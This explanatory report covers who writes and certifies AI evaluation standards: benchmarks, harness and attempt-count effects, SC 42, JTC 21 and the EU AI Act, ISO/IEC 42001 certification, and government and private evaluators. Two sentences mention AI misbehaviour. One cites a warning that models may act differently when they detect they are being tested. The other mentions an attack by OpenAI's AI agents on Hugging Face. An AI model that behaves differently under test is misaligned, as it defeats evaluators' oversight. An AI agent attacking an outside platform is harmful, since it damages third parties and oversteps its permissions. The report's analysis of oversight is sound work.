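# Who writes and certifies AI evaluation standards, and how market power forms around the certifying body

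## What is an AI evaluation standard, and what does a certificate say?

An AI evaluation standard is a written, agreed specification of what to test in an AI system, how to test it and what counts as a pass. Makers of lifts, plugs and pacemakers have long worked to such standards, but AI developers have mostly tested their own models by methods they chose themselves. Governments, insurers and customers now want firmer standards, because passing can determine whether a company may sell a model, whether an insurer will cover it and how a court treats the company if something goes wrong.

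A standards body writes and revises the criteria. A certifier tests or audits against them and issues the verdict. One organisation can be both, and either can come under pressure from the companies it judges. Consistent practices for AI evaluation are "only beginning to emerge", according to *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, a January 2026 notice in which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) asked for comments on voluntary guidance.

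### Benchmarks, evaluations and standards

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which lets different people score different models in the same way. SWE-bench Verified, one of the best-known benchmarks, consists of 500 tasks in repairing real software. An evaluation is the whole procedure of measuring what an AI system can do or how it behaves under stated conditions. It may use several benchmarks or none. Usage varies, however. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a guide by the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (a network of government AI institutes), uses "evaluation" to mean a single set of tasks and notes in a footnote that others call this a benchmark.

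A standard differs from both in how it is made. Roberts and Ziosi, in *Can we standardise the frontier of AI?*, use the definition from ISO and the IEC, two of the main international standards organisations: a document "established by consensus and approved by a recognized body". A developer can publish a benchmark alone, but an evaluation standard requires other people's agreement and adds a line between pass and fail. Abdu and Jacobs (2026), in *AI Evaluation and the Standards Metaphor*, argue that companies and governments blur this difference by describing evaluations in the language of standards, which gives a company's own test an authority that elsewhere comes from experts reaching agreement in a recognised forum. They acknowledge that standards and testing have long been close in other technical fields, so they object to the missing process rather than to testing itself.

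A management-system standard sets requirements for how an organisation runs itself, such as who assesses risks, who signs off a release, and which records the staff keep. ISO/IEC 42001 is the one for AI. A certificate against it covers procedures, so a company could hold one while selling a model that no outsider has tested for dangerous abilities.

### From a goal to a consequence

Suppose a legislature wants AI models to be "not dangerous in cyberattack". Nobody can test for that phrase as it stands. Before anyone can use it to keep a product off the market, people have to make several choices, and different people could make each one.

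| Step | In the cyberattack case | The choice | Who could make it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | Models should not be dangerous in cyberattack | Which harms matter | Legislature, regulator, developer |
| Criterion | Ability to break into a simulated company network unaided | Which observable ability stands in for the danger | Standards body, government institute, developer |
| Test protocol | Tools, budget, number of attempts, scoring | How hard to push the model | Standards body, or the certifier where the standard is silent |
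| Threshold | Success rate below 50% | How much ability is too much | Regulator, standards body, developer |
| Verdict | Pass, fail or "cannot rule out" | What to do with doubtful evidence | Certifier, government tester, developer |
| Consequence | Sale, restricted access, no sale | What a fail costs | Legislature, regulator, insurer, buyer, developer |

OpenAI went through this chain publicly in the summer of 2026 with a model called Astra. The company's rulebook for dangerous capabilities, the Preparedness Framework, has a "Critical" level for cybersecurity. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) describes two ways a model can reach that level. The model can find and build working zero-day exploits (attacks on flaws the software's maker does not know about) in many well-defended critical systems with no human help, or it can devise and carry out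 a new kind of attack on a hardened target when given only a broad aim. Neither description includes a numerical threshold, so evaluators have to judge what counts as "many" or "hardened".

On August 7, after a few days of internal tests and some expert assessments, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level. It tightened security around the model and paused internal work that did not yet meet the new controls. When OpenAI released Astra on September 3, it concluded that the model had crossed the Critical threshold, according to its *Safety overview* (2026). It launched the model with stronger protection against misuse and planned to open the most advanced cyber abilities first to a group of testers. OpenAI had chosen the goal, the criterion, the threshold and the consequence, and it also decided whether Astra had crossed the threshold.

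Fathom's *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream* describes another way to divide the work, which the nonprofit has spent two years promoting. Government would set the outcomes, licensed private organisations would verify them, and developers would build. This keeps developers from judging their own work. But if government sets only the outcomes, somebody still has to choose the criterion and the protocol, and perhaps the threshold, and those choices make up much of the real decision. Roberts and Ziosi, who interviewed 50 experts on AI standards, similarly conclude that international standards are too general to be enough for advanced AI and need detailed technical specifications beneath them.

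The International Network's guide tells evaluators to define what they want to measure before they choose a test, and then to ask whether the test measures it. It also warns that automatic grading draws people towards criteria a machine can score. For example, a machine can easily score whether a model finds a password hidden in a simulated network, but it can't easily score harm to a hospital.

A voluntary standard can later acquire legal force. Roberts and Ziosi explain that governments may write standards into legislation. Under the EU's AI Act, a company that follows the official European standards will be presumed to comply with the law.

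### Who vouches for the result

ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2020) sorts assessments of any product, service or organisation by who carries them out. In a first-party assessment, the provider checks its own product, as OpenAI did with Astra. An assessment by an outside consultant whom the provider controls is still first-party. In a second-party assessment, someone with a user's interest in the product checks it, typically a buyer, though regulators acting for consumers also count. A third-party assessor is independent of the provider and has no user interest in the product.

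A declaration is a provider's own statement that its product meets the requirements, and certification is the same statement made by a third party. Accreditation is formal recognition that a certifier is competent, impartial and consistent in a particular kind of assessment. The accreditation body assesses the certifier, not the model. Under the ISO/IEC definitions, an accreditation body's authority can come from government, contracts, market acceptance or the owner of the certification scheme, so no state has to be involved at any stage. The scheme owner can be a trade association or the certifier itself.

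ISO/IEC distinguishes independence, which is freedom from another organisation's control, from impartiality, which is objectivity about the outcome. A certifier that no developer controls may still favour a developer whose next contract it hopes to win.

A certificate states only that a named product or company met specified requirements, within a stated scope, on the evidence that the certifier reviewed. A pass on the cyberattack test would mean that the result was below the threshold under that protocol. It would not establish safety even for cyberattack, and it would give a buyer no information about biological weapons. ISO/IEC adds that the statement does not by itself give any contractual or legal guarantee, so a certificate can shield a company in court only if a statute or contract makes it do so.

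### The harness

A language model on its own only takes in text and produces more text. To have it attempt a break-in, a tester wraps it in software called a harness, or scaffold, which supplies tools such as a command line, gives the model a record of its earlier steps, and stops the run when the budget runs out. *MedicalHarness* (2026) defines the harness by its control over the input the model receives, how the model's actions run, and when the episode ends. The score therefore reflects both the model and the harness.

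Researchers disagree about how much the harness matters. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness*, think it often matters more than the model. On SWE-bench Pro, another test of software repair, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 45.9% in a standardised harness and 55.4% in Anthropic's Claude Code, while six leading models in the standardised harness scored within 4.9 points of one another. Liu and Han (2026), in *What Does a Harness Buy?*, object that nearly all such comparisons rest on single runs. They cite an earlier experiment in which the scores from ten identical reruns of one setup differed by up to 6 points on SWE-bench Verified.

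Liu and Han therefore ran seven models through three harnesses and repeated runs with nothing changed. On the 45 hardest tasks, changing the harness altered the outcome of 13% of tasks at the median, and so did simply rerunning them. Earlier comparisons lacked this control, and the result makes it doubtful that any harness gives a general advantage in coding. Some pairings of harness and model did show large effects, with one harness trailing by 8 to 9 points with one model and leading by 14 with another. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) also found that the effect of the harness depends on the benchmark. On a scale where 1 means that harnesses rank the models alike, agreement ranged from 0.15 to 0.85, with wide margins of error. If the effect depends on the pairing, a standards body cannot remove it with a fixed correction.

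A protocol can specify one harness for everyone, which makes results easier to compare. It can also take the best result from several harnesses, which suits a test for danger because an attacker will also use whatever works. *Assessing GPT-5.6 Sol Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*, from the security firm Irregular, reports the best result from several harnesses. Small settings also affect results. Liu and Han had to discard early runs because, with web access switched on, two families of models fetched the published fix from the internet in 71% of their trials.

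Results also depend on the budget, usually a cap on tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes. *More compute, more capability*, a paper from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), reports how scores changed as the institute varied the cap. About 8% of its narrower cyber tasks were solved only with 10 million tokens or more. No model completed The Last Ones, a simulated network attack that would take a human expert about 20 hours, with less than 30 million. A larger budget doesn't always help, and scores on a health benchmark levelled off early. But if scores are still rising at the largest budget tested, they are a lower bound on what the model can do, so a low cap makes it easier to pass a test that requires the model to lack a dangerous capability.

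### How the rule on attempts can decide the verdict

Take a hypothetical case. A model solves a dangerous task in 10% of its attempts, and the standard fails any model whose success rate reaches 50%. If the protocol allows one attempt, the model scores 10% and passes. If it allows ten independent attempts and counts one success as enough, the chance that all ten fail is 0.9^10, or about 35%, so the model succeeds with probability

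1 − 0.9^10 ≈ 65%

and fails the test. The model is the same in both cases, and so is the threshold. The verdict flips between the sixth attempt (47%) and the seventh (52%).

The right rule depends on the attacker. An attacker who can easily retry unnoticed needs only one success, while one whose first failure sets off an alarm gets only one attempt. The arithmetic also assumes that every attempt is independent and has the same chance of success. If the model always solves ten of a hundred tasks and never solves the other ninety, its average success rate is 10%, and allowing ten attempts per task doesn't raise it.

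GPT-5.5 completed The Last Ones in 2 of 10 attempts, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. The model has the dangerous ability under a rule that requires only one full success, but not under a rule that requires a 50% success rate on single attempts. Ten attempts are also too few to estimate the rate precisely. At the usual 95% confidence, 2 in 10 is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 3% to 56%, so the true rate could be above or below the hypothetical 50% limit.

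### Why measurement is unsettled

Researchers call a benchmark saturated when the best models score so close to its ceiling, and to each other, that it no longer separates them. In *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) found high or very high saturation in 29 of 60 language-model benchmarks. They divide the gap between the best and fifth-best scores by its standard error to get R, then compute exp(−R²), which approaches 1 as the gap becomes small relative to the error; 0.7 and above counts as high. The count of 29 depends on their use of the square root of the number of test items in the error formula, which is meant to stop huge benchmarks from dominating but makes scores look noisier than the usual calculation would. With the full number, only 18% of benchmarks stayed in the same saturation band, although the order from least to most saturated hardly changed.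 Keeping the questions secret made no visible difference to saturation, but only four of the 60 benchmarks were private.

Some tests of dangerous abilities are already too easy for the newest models. AISI reported that recent models succeed nearly every time on the longest tasks in its narrow cyber suite, and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports a score of 100% for that model on ExploitBench, a security benchmark. Scores this high can still show that a model has crossed a threshold, but not how far past it the model is or whether its successor is more dangerous.

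Evaluators also often rely on unstated assumptions or leave out the margin of error, according to NIST's view as summarised in ExecutiveGov's *NIST Publishes New Guidance to Strengthen AI Benchmark Evaluations*. NIST has proposed a statistical method that in many cases gives more precise margins, and demonstrated it on 22 models and three benchmarks. Liu and Han's figures show why margins of error are needed, since with 45 tasks a tester would detect a true difference of a dozen points only about half the time.

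The system being tested can also change. In August 2026, OpenAI was using two different models named "GPT-5.6 Sol", a July version and an August version, in different products. Weeks after Astra's release, OpenAI (2026) added an appendix to the model's safety documentation to cover Dots, always-on agents that run on Astra. Popular coding harnesses put out more than two releases a day, by a count that Liu and Han cite. Companies that host a model can also alter its abilities, for instance by compressing it to save money, and the International Network warns that a model may behave differently when it detects cues that it is being tested. The usual remedy is what ISO/IEC calls surveillance, which means repeating the assessment to keep the certificate valid, and suspending or withdrawing the certificate if the product no longer conforms. Whoever writes the scheme also chooses how often to repeat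 the assessment.

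## Who writes the standards for testing AI?

Five kinds of organisation write test criteria for AI: international standards committees, European committees working at the EU's request, government institutes, industry consortia and the developers themselves. They differ in who has a vote, how long the work takes and whether anyone has to follow the criteria. The European committees are among the slowest, but their documents can become part of EU law. Developers are the fastest, and for the newest models they often set the thresholds themselves, as OpenAI did with Astra.

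### The international committee

ISO and the IEC run a joint committee on AI, SC 42, whose members are countries rather than companies. Each country's national standards body sends experts to help draft the standards and casts a single vote. Roberts and Ziosi counted 45 participating countries and 25 observers. By July 2026 the committee had published 44 standards and was developing another 48, according to Portail Qualité, Luxembourg's public portal on standards.

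An ISO standard takes 18, 24 or 36 months to develop, partly because the drafters have to reach consensus. Following it is voluntary, but it may gain force indirectly because a World Trade Organization agreement encourages governments to base their technical rules on international standards, with broad exceptions. SC 42 has published definitions, guidance on managing risk and methods for measuring bias.

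Roberts and Ziosi, two Oxford researchers, relied on interviews because very little public data exists on who drafts these standards, and none on who adopts them. They chose 50 experts with varied roles: people who write standards in formal bodies, people in competing organisations such as consortia, and people in government and business who use the results. They included outsiders because standards-makers have a stake in their own institution. To keep the questions concrete, they focused on one case, fairness and bias in large language models. Fairness is more contested than, for example, whether a model can write a working exploit, and they do not present the case as representative of all AI standards.

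The interviewees generally respected the formal bodies' procedures, but many said that participants did not compete on equal terms. Civil society groups, small companies and countries of the Global South participate less because of the time and money required. One interviewee estimated that a newcomer needs more than 18 months to become comfortable with the process. Another said that large technology companies pay experts to spend 80 hours a week on standards, while civil society experts struggle to find five hours.

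The rule of one country, one vote limits companies' influence less than it seems to. Some interviewees said large companies place experts on several national committees at once. A company with offices in ten countries could influence ten votes this way without formally holding any.

Interviewees said OpenAI and several other developers of advanced AI were largely absent from the formal standards bodies. These companies have no tradition of taking part and, unlike makers of network equipment, don't need a common standard for their products to work. They put their effort into organisations that work faster instead.

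ISO has quicker routes. Under one, an outside organisation writes a specification and submits it for approval as an ISO document. Roberts and Ziosi warn that the lighter scrutiny makes it easier for companies to capture the process, and they consider even these routes slow compared with AI development.

### The European committee and presumption of conformity

The EU's AI Act states in general terms what providers of high-risk AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants, must do, and leaves much of the technical detail to European standards. The EU has regulated products this way since 1985. For AI, two private standards organisations, CEN and CENELEC, set up a joint committee, JTC 21, in June 2021. The European Commission described how the committee works in a February 2026 reply to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions.

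The Commission first sends CEN and CENELEC a formal request. For AI, it did so in 2023 and sent a revised request in 2025. Experts appointed by the national standards bodies write a draft, and anyone may comment on it through those bodies in a public enquiry. The national bodies then hold a formal vote. The Commission checks the final text against the AI Act and, if satisfied, publishes a reference to the standard in the EU's Official Journal. The standard has legal effect only once this reference is published.

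That effect is a presumption of conformity, which means the law treats a company that follows the standard as meeting the requirements the standard covers. For example, if the Act requires an appropriate level of accuracy and a standard specifies how to test for it, the law presumes that a company meeting the standard has an accurate enough system. A company may ignore the standard, but it must then find its own way to prove compliance. Few companies will want to do that, so Roberts and Ziosi call the European standards "de facto mandatory".

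The Commission has no vote in JTC 21. Seven of its officials attend as observers and explain the law to the experts, but they don't draft anything. The Commission's power lies in refusing to cite a standard. In February 2025 about a dozen officials reviewed all the drafts and found problems with their level of detail, their scope and how they fitted together. The Commission also rejected ISO/IEC 42001, the international management-system standard, as a way to meet the Act's rules on quality management, concluding that the standard and the Act have different ideas of risk and different aims. A company certified against ISO/IEC 42001 is therefore not presumed to meet those rules.

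If a standard proves inadequate, the Commission can write its own "common specifications", though in February 2026 it had no plans to do so. The European Parliament and national governments can object to a standard after it has been cited.

The EU also pays four organisations to represent small businesses, consumers, the environment and workers in all kinds of standard-setting. Annual funding ranges from €366,000 for the European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC) to €1.65 million for Small Business Standards, which chairs the JTC 21 group responsible for risk management, quality management and conformity assessment. Outsiders therefore hold some important positions, but ETUC (2026) complained in a January 2026 presentation to standards officials that only "professional" standardisers can afford to take part. ETUC has a right to give a formal opinion, but described this as having "limited teeth".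 To affect a vote, it must persuade the national bodies, and it does not have an expert for each of the 34.

The request to JTC 21 covers high-risk systems, so the committee is not writing the kind of test that OpenAI applied to Astra. For general-purpose models, the European Commission has endorsed a code of practice, according to its *General FAQ*. Developers who sign the code commit to writing their own safety frameworks.

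### How late standards delayed the law

JTC 21 is far behind schedule. Its draft on AI risk management was due to go out for public enquiry by February 12, 2025, but did not go out until May 7, 2026, according to iTeh Standards' catalogue entry, *AI Risk Management* (2026). Publication is planned for March 30, 2027.

The quality management standard, EN 18286, is further along. National bodies finished voting on it on June 11, 2026, according to iTeh Standards' *Artificial intelligence* (2026). Digital Policy Alert, a regulation tracker, dates its adoption to July 12 and its entry into force to October 14. The standard does not confer a presumption of conformity on either date, because the Commission begins its own review only after CEN and CENELEC publish a standard.

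To catch up, CEN and CENELEC (2025) announced emergency measures in October 2025 to shorten the procedure. A draft can skip the formal vote if the national bodies approve it at the enquiry stage, and remaining comments wait for the next version. ETUC (2025) reported that small groups of experts who were already active would finish the drafts. These changes save months but favour people who are already taking part. An objection from a latecomer may have to wait for a revision, while companies rely on the text as it stands.

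In June 2026, the European Parliament adopted the Digital Omnibus on AI, which postponed the duties for high-risk systems that were due to apply from August 2026. Stand-alone systems in eight sensitive categories, such as employment, now have until December 2, 2027 (Mills, 2026, *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027*). AI that forms part of products already under EU safety law has until August 2028. The duties in the eight categories did not change, and the rules on telling people that they are dealing with an AI took effect in August 2026 as planned. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, considers the Act too demanding and calls the changes "more cosmetic than real" because they only bought Brussels time.

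The law's postponement hasn't gained much time. If the risk-management standard appears on schedule, eight months will remain for the Commission to review and cite it and for companies to adapt. The episode also shows that standards bodies have power even when they mean well, because lawmakers who leave the technical detail to a committee come to depend on its timetable. This committee's delays helped to postpone the law.

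According to The Brussels Times' *EU proposal aims to slash standard-setting time amid innovation pressures* (2026), the Commission proposed in October 2026 to cut the average time to develop a European standard from six years to four, which is roughly how long ChatGPT has existed. The proposal would also let other standards organisations contribute, and would make wider use of outside specifications under defined conditions. These changes may matter more for AI because they could give consortia a route into EU law.

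### The Ombudswoman's inquiry

Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that monitors lobbying, complained to the European Ombudsman in July 2025 about the secrecy of this process. The public cannot read JTC 21's minutes or find out who sits on the committee and whom they work for. Even on the committee's internal platform, Commission officials see only which national body appointed each expert. The group also complained that large technology companies dominate the committee, which the Commission disputes.

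The complaint rested on two judgments of the EU's Court of Justice. In 2016 the court held that the Commission must monitor in detail how harmonised standards are written. In 2024 it ruled that such standards form part of EU law and that an overriding public interest requires their disclosure. Yet the European Commission (2025) had told the campaigners in a letter that it was "not responsible for the content" that CEN and CENELEC produce. By February 2026 it was emphasising its responsibilities before, during and after drafting.

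The Commission argued that the 2024 ruling does not cover drafts or minutes, because a draft is not law until it is cited in the Official Journal. It also said that releasing them would harm the commercial interests of CEN and CENELEC. Corporate Europe Observatory had proposed applying the rules for the Commission's own expert groups, whose members must declare that they have no conflict of interest. The Commission answered that this would exclude the staff of AI companies, whose expertise the committee needs. That is a fair objection to banning conflicts of interest, but not to publishing experts' employers, which would exclude nobody.

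In an April 2026 letter, published as the European Ombudsman's *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability* (2026), Ombudswoman Teresa Anjinho noted that the court had not decided whether the public interest also extends to minutes and lists of participants. She asked what legal means the Commission had to demand more openness.

The European Ombudsman found no maladministration in her decision of November 25, 2026. According to the summary in her *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026), she was satisfied that the Commission had taken concrete steps to hold the standards bodies to account and that its review of finished standards is meaningful. She still encouraged the Commission to press those bodies for more transparency and made several non-binding suggestions. The decision supports the Commission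 on oversight, but the public still cannot check who drafted a given clause.

### Government institutes and industry consortia

NIST, part of the US Commerce Department, writes voluntary guidance. Outsiders can comment on drafts, but NIST staff decide what to change. CAISI, the NIST unit that tests frontier models, also works on evaluation methods. In its "zero drafts" project, NIST collects views on an early text before passing it to a formal standards committee. It hopes this will widen participation and save time. Some of the civil society people Roberts and Ziosi interviewed were sceptical, saying that only full participation gives real influence.

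The UK AI Security Institute designs tests such as The Last Ones, a simulated network attack, and publishes guidance on evaluating models. It can't require a developer to meet a threshold.

MLCommons, an engineering consortium, produces benchmarks for performance and safety. The Frontier Model Forum, which Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023, is a narrower group of companies that build frontier models. It publishes technical reports on topics such as safety frameworks.

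Roberts and Ziosi observe that these organisations' documents often serve the same purpose as standards, though none of them are standards in the ISO sense. The organisations also work faster, and more closely with AI companies, than formal standards bodies do. Interviewees felt overwhelmed by the resulting number of options, and a company can choose the criteria that suit it best.

Some of this work can feed into formal standards. MLCommons has an official liaison with the ISO/IEC committees on AI, so one of its benchmarks could become the detailed test for a general international standard. The government institutes have also been writing specifications for evaluating models, but they have weaker links to the formal standards system.

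### Developers' own rules

A safety framework, such as OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, states which abilities a developer considers dangerous and what it will do if it finds them. A model card, or system card, reports what the developer found when it tested a particular model. The developer writes both and can revise its framework without anyone else's consent.

AI companies that write their own thresholds can see their newest model before anyone else and can change a test within days if the model turns out to be stronger than expected. A formal committee would need longer than that just to agree on its terms. But the thresholds differ between companies. If two companies both report that a model stayed below their "high" level for biological weapons, a reader can't assume that each model would pass the other company's tests. A company's framework also has legal force only when a law, a contract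 or a regulator requires the company to follow it.

| Author | Who decides | Who pays | Speed | Legal force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SC 42 | National standards bodies, one vote each | Mainly members and sales of standards | 18 to 36 months | Voluntary, unless a law adopts the standard |
| JTC 21 | National standards bodies, then the Commission on citation | Members, sales and EU grants | Six years on average for European standards | Presumption of conformity after citation |
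| NIST and CAISI | Agency staff, after public comment | US government | No fixed period | Voluntary |
| UK AI Security Institute | Institute staff | UK government | Faster than formal committees | None by itself |
| MLCommons | The consortium | Mainly members | Faster than formal committees | None by itself |
| Frontier Model Forum | Member companies | Member companies | Faster than formal committees | None by itself |
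| Developer | The company | The company | Days, if it wishes | None by itself |

### The case for private standards

Mueller and Yoo (2025) argue in *Taking Standards Seriously* that private standards are the most promising way to govern AI, without claiming that they are ideal. They think private standards should be compared with government regulation as it exists, including the EU's AI Act. In this they follow the economist Harold Demsetz, who warned against rejecting an arrangement because it falls short of a perfect one that nobody can build.

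Mueller and Yoo see several advantages in voluntary standards over legislation. People who work with the technology help write the rules, so the rules draw on knowledge that legislators lack. Standards bodies can respond to a new development faster than a parliament can amend a statute. Because adoption is voluntary, rival standards can compete, and users can keep the ones that work. Standards also cross borders more easily than laws. Mueller and Yoo acknowledge that nobody has to obey a voluntary standard, that the process may lack democratic legitimacy, and that industry may capture it. They think careful design and government support can keep these problems manageable.

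The record so far fits only part of this. The list of advantages includes both speed and broad participation, but no single body in the field offers both. JTC 21 has been slow, though Mueller and Yoo could fairly reply that it drafts to a government's order and has to satisfy a statute. SC 42 has neither constraint and still needs 18 months or more. Consortia move faster but draw on a smaller circle of participants, which in the Frontier Model Forum's case are the same companies that will be tested.

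A deeper disagreement is over whether private standards in other industries are a good precedent for AI. Mueller and Yoo point to the internet, mobile networks and cybersecurity, where private standards have become the main form of governance. Roberts and Ziosi reply that internet standards let products connect to each other. A phone that ignores the network's standard can't make calls, so its maker complies without being forced. But a developer that skips a test for dangerous abilities saves money, and the harm falls on someone else, such as a hospital whose computers an attacker has locked. Companies therefore have less reason to write or follow a demanding standard for such tests unless somebody pushes them.

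Mueller and Yoo consider cybersecurity a better precedent, because security standards also protect outsiders and customers can insist on a certificate. In some industries, a few dominant buyers require certificates from their suppliers. Roberts and Ziosi doubt that this will work as well for advanced AI, whose customers are spread across every sector. They found that some companies had adopted ISO/IEC 42001, but adoption of international AI standards was otherwise low.

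### Value judgements in technical form

Formal committees expect people to argue on technical grounds. This works well for the dimensions of a shipping container, but when a standard concerns fairness or how much danger is acceptable, arguing this way can make a moral or political choice look like a measurement.

The four-fifths rule, a US test for possible discrimination, would flag a hiring system that selects 50% of male applicants but fewer than 40% of women. The threshold reflects a judgment about how large a gap society should tolerate before anyone has to explain it. Other countries have judged differently, and one interviewee told Roberts and Ziosi that a system built to this rule would be illegal to deploy in the UK. In one report, ISO and the IEC avoided making such a judgment by treating bias as a special case of inaccuracy and leaving "fairness" aside. This keeps the committee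 within its expertise, but someone still has to choose which errors matter and for whom.

Tests for danger raise the same difficulty. Whether to set the limit for cyberattacks at a 10% or a 50% success rate depends on how much risk the public should bear, and engineers have no special authority to decide that. Corporate Europe Observatory raised a related concern with the Commission, noting that the AI Act is the first law to use harmonised standards for explicit questions of fundamental rights rather than mainly for product safety. Some interviewees were less worried because they thought a standard could give general technical guidance without prescribing an ethical position.

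To widen participation, Roberts and Ziosi recommend small, continuing grants for academics and for people from the Global South. But they also found in their interviews that newcomers who could attend only now and then slowed the work further by reopening questions the committee had almost settled.

Their main proposal is that formal bodies handle general procedures and well-understood problems, while consortia and government institutes write the detailed tests for the newest systems. This division suits the speed at which each can work. However, as the arithmetic of repeated attempts showed, details such as the number of tries can decide whether a model passes, and the proposal would leave many of those details to organisations in which civil society and most countries have no vote.

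## Who tests and certifies AI systems, and who approves the testers?

Three kinds of outsider check the work of AI companies: commercial certifiers, government institutes, and private evaluators that developers invite in. Accreditors approve the certifiers, who examine how a company manages AI but do not test its models. The government institutes and private evaluators do test models, but no accreditor approves them.

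### Certifying how a company manages AI

ISO and the IEC published ISO/IEC 42001, their management-system standard for AI, in December 2023. It requires a company to set a policy on AI, assess the risks of its systems and their effects on people, assign responsibilities, keep records and audit itself. An annex lists 38 controls, such as recording where training data came from. The company decides which controls apply to it and must justify leaving any out.

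A company that wants a certificate chooses a certifier and pays it. The certifier's auditors read the company's documents, then interview staff and sample records to see whether people follow the written procedures. If the auditors find a serious gap, the company must close it before the certifier issues the certificate. The certificate normally lasts three years, with a check at least once a year. Companies usually publicise the certificate and keep the audit report to themselves. Losing the certificate carries no legal penalty in itself, though a customer may require the company to have one.

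ISO/IEC 42006, which followed in July 2025, sets requirements for the certifiers. It adds to the general rules for auditing management systems by specifying what auditors must know about AI and how to calculate the time an audit needs. A national accreditor checks certifiers against these rules, partly by watching their auditors at work, and can suspend a certifier that falls short. The UK's accreditor, the United Kingdom Accreditation Service, accredited the certifier BSI in January 2026. BSI is also the UK's national standards body, so it holds the UK's vote on SC 42, the committee responsible for ISO/IEC 42001, while also selling certificates against that standard. The accreditor must confirm that BSI keeps the two roles separate.

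This chain of approval is the most complete in the field, but it only indirectly concerns what a model can do. Anthropic, for example, announced in January 2025 that an accredited certifier had certified it against ISO/IEC 42001. The certificate means that auditors found a working process for assessing risks, but it doesn't show whether the latest Claude is more dangerous than the one before. A company could also set itself a lenient risk limit, follow its procedures and keep its certificate.

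### Self-assessment and notified bodies in the EU

The EU's AI Act comes closer to certifying the product itself. A notified body is a certifier that a national authority has designated to assess products under EU law. Most providers of high-risk AI will never need one, because in seven of the eight sensitive categories, including employment and education, the provider assesses its own system and signs a declaration that it complies.

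The exception is biometrics, such as a system that picks out faces in a crowd. Providers of these systems may assess themselves only if they have fully applied European standards that the Commission has cited, or the Commission's own specifications. Otherwise they must go to a notified body. The delays at JTC 21 therefore affect who checks these systems as well as when the law applies. For AI inside products that already have their own safety law, such as medical devices, the provider follows that law's procedure, which often involves a notified body for riskier products.

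The provider chooses and pays the notified body, but the law gives that body more power than an ISO/IEC 42001 auditor has. The notified body can examine the training and test data, run its own tests if the provider's are inadequate and, as a last resort, demand access to the trained model and its parameters. If it refuses a certificate, the provider may not sell the system. If the refusal is because of the training data, the provider must retrain the system before applying again. The provider must also declare that it has not lodged the same application with another notified body, which makes it harder to shop around for a lenient one.

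None of this covers frontier models as such. The Commission's AI Office supervises general-purpose models and can evaluate them itself. Under the code of practice for these models, signatories should bring in qualified independent evaluators for the riskiest ones, with exceptions that include failing to find any. Developers have to find the evaluators themselves, and there is no official list of qualified ones.

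### Government testers

Government institutes test frontier models mainly by agreement with developers. In August 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic signed agreements that gave the US AI Safety Institute, which later became CAISI, access to major new models before and after release. The UK AI Security Institute also tests models with developers' cooperation, and the two institutes have tested some models jointly. A US executive order in June 2026 also addressed pre-release access.

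The version a tester receives matters because later training can add abilities or remove safeguards. In a Future of Life Institute survey (2025), OpenAI said that outside assessors of its o3 model had received both early versions and the final launch candidates. It named the two government institutes and three private groups: METR, Apollo Research and Pattern Labs (now Irregular). But *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) found that most evaluators could only query a model and read its replies, as an ordinary customer would. A few collaborations with government institutes also included access to internal documents and the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before answering.

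Taxpayers fund both institutes, so neither risks losing fees over unfavorable findings. They can still lose access, since a company can leave a voluntary agreement. Both institutes publish some of their results, and developers report others in system cards. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that it reports them "where possible and relevant", so OpenAI decides which ones to include.

A poor result has no automatic consequence under such agreements, but Brundage and colleagues cite cases in which developers fixed safety problems that the two institutes had found before release. This worked because the companies wanted to know about the problems. The cases are weaker evidence of what developers would do if a fix were expensive or delayed a launch.

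The same paper argues against relying mainly on governments, on the grounds that most of them struggle to hire and keep specialists and to match the pace of private research, and that one institution should not hold all the power over AI oversight. It favours private auditors under public supervision. Several of its authors have an interest in that conclusion because they work for organisations that evaluate AI models or want to expand the market for doing so, including METR, Apollo Research and Transluce. The point about expertise also fits the UK poorly, since its government institute built The Last Ones and did some of the most careful work on token budgets.

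### Private evaluators at Anthropic

For several years, developers have invited private evaluators to test unreleased models. OpenAI has done so since GPT-4, and for GPT-5 it arranged outside tests of long autonomous work, deception, laboratory planning and cyberattack. In these tests, the evaluators mostly worked outside the companies. In August 2026 Anthropic began letting some evaluators work inside the company, and OpenAI announced a similar programme in November.

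The change followed an attack by OpenAI's AI agents on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models. In September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed placing outside evaluators in the leading companies, and OpenAI's Sam Altman promised the evaluators "employee-like access". Companies also signed a White House accord pledging to work with independent auditors or evaluators, according to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026).

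In that October 15 announcement, Anthropic said it had started giving such access to METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models. Six METR staff have company equipment, desks and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's risk assessment teams, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic encourages employees to share information with the METR staff as they would with colleagues.

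Anthropic doesn't pay METR for this work. METR takes no donations from AI companies or their staff and gets its money from individuals, charities and public bodies such as the UK AI Security Institute, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家's *应对AI风险，Anthropic向外部AI监督机构开放类员工访问权限* (2026). The site also reports that critics still see a conflict of interest in the arrangement and want stronger government supervision. Anthropic compares the METR team to the examiners whom regulators station inside large banks. METR has similar access but not the same authority, because a bank examiner represents a regulator that can issue orders, and the bank cannot ask the examiner to leave.

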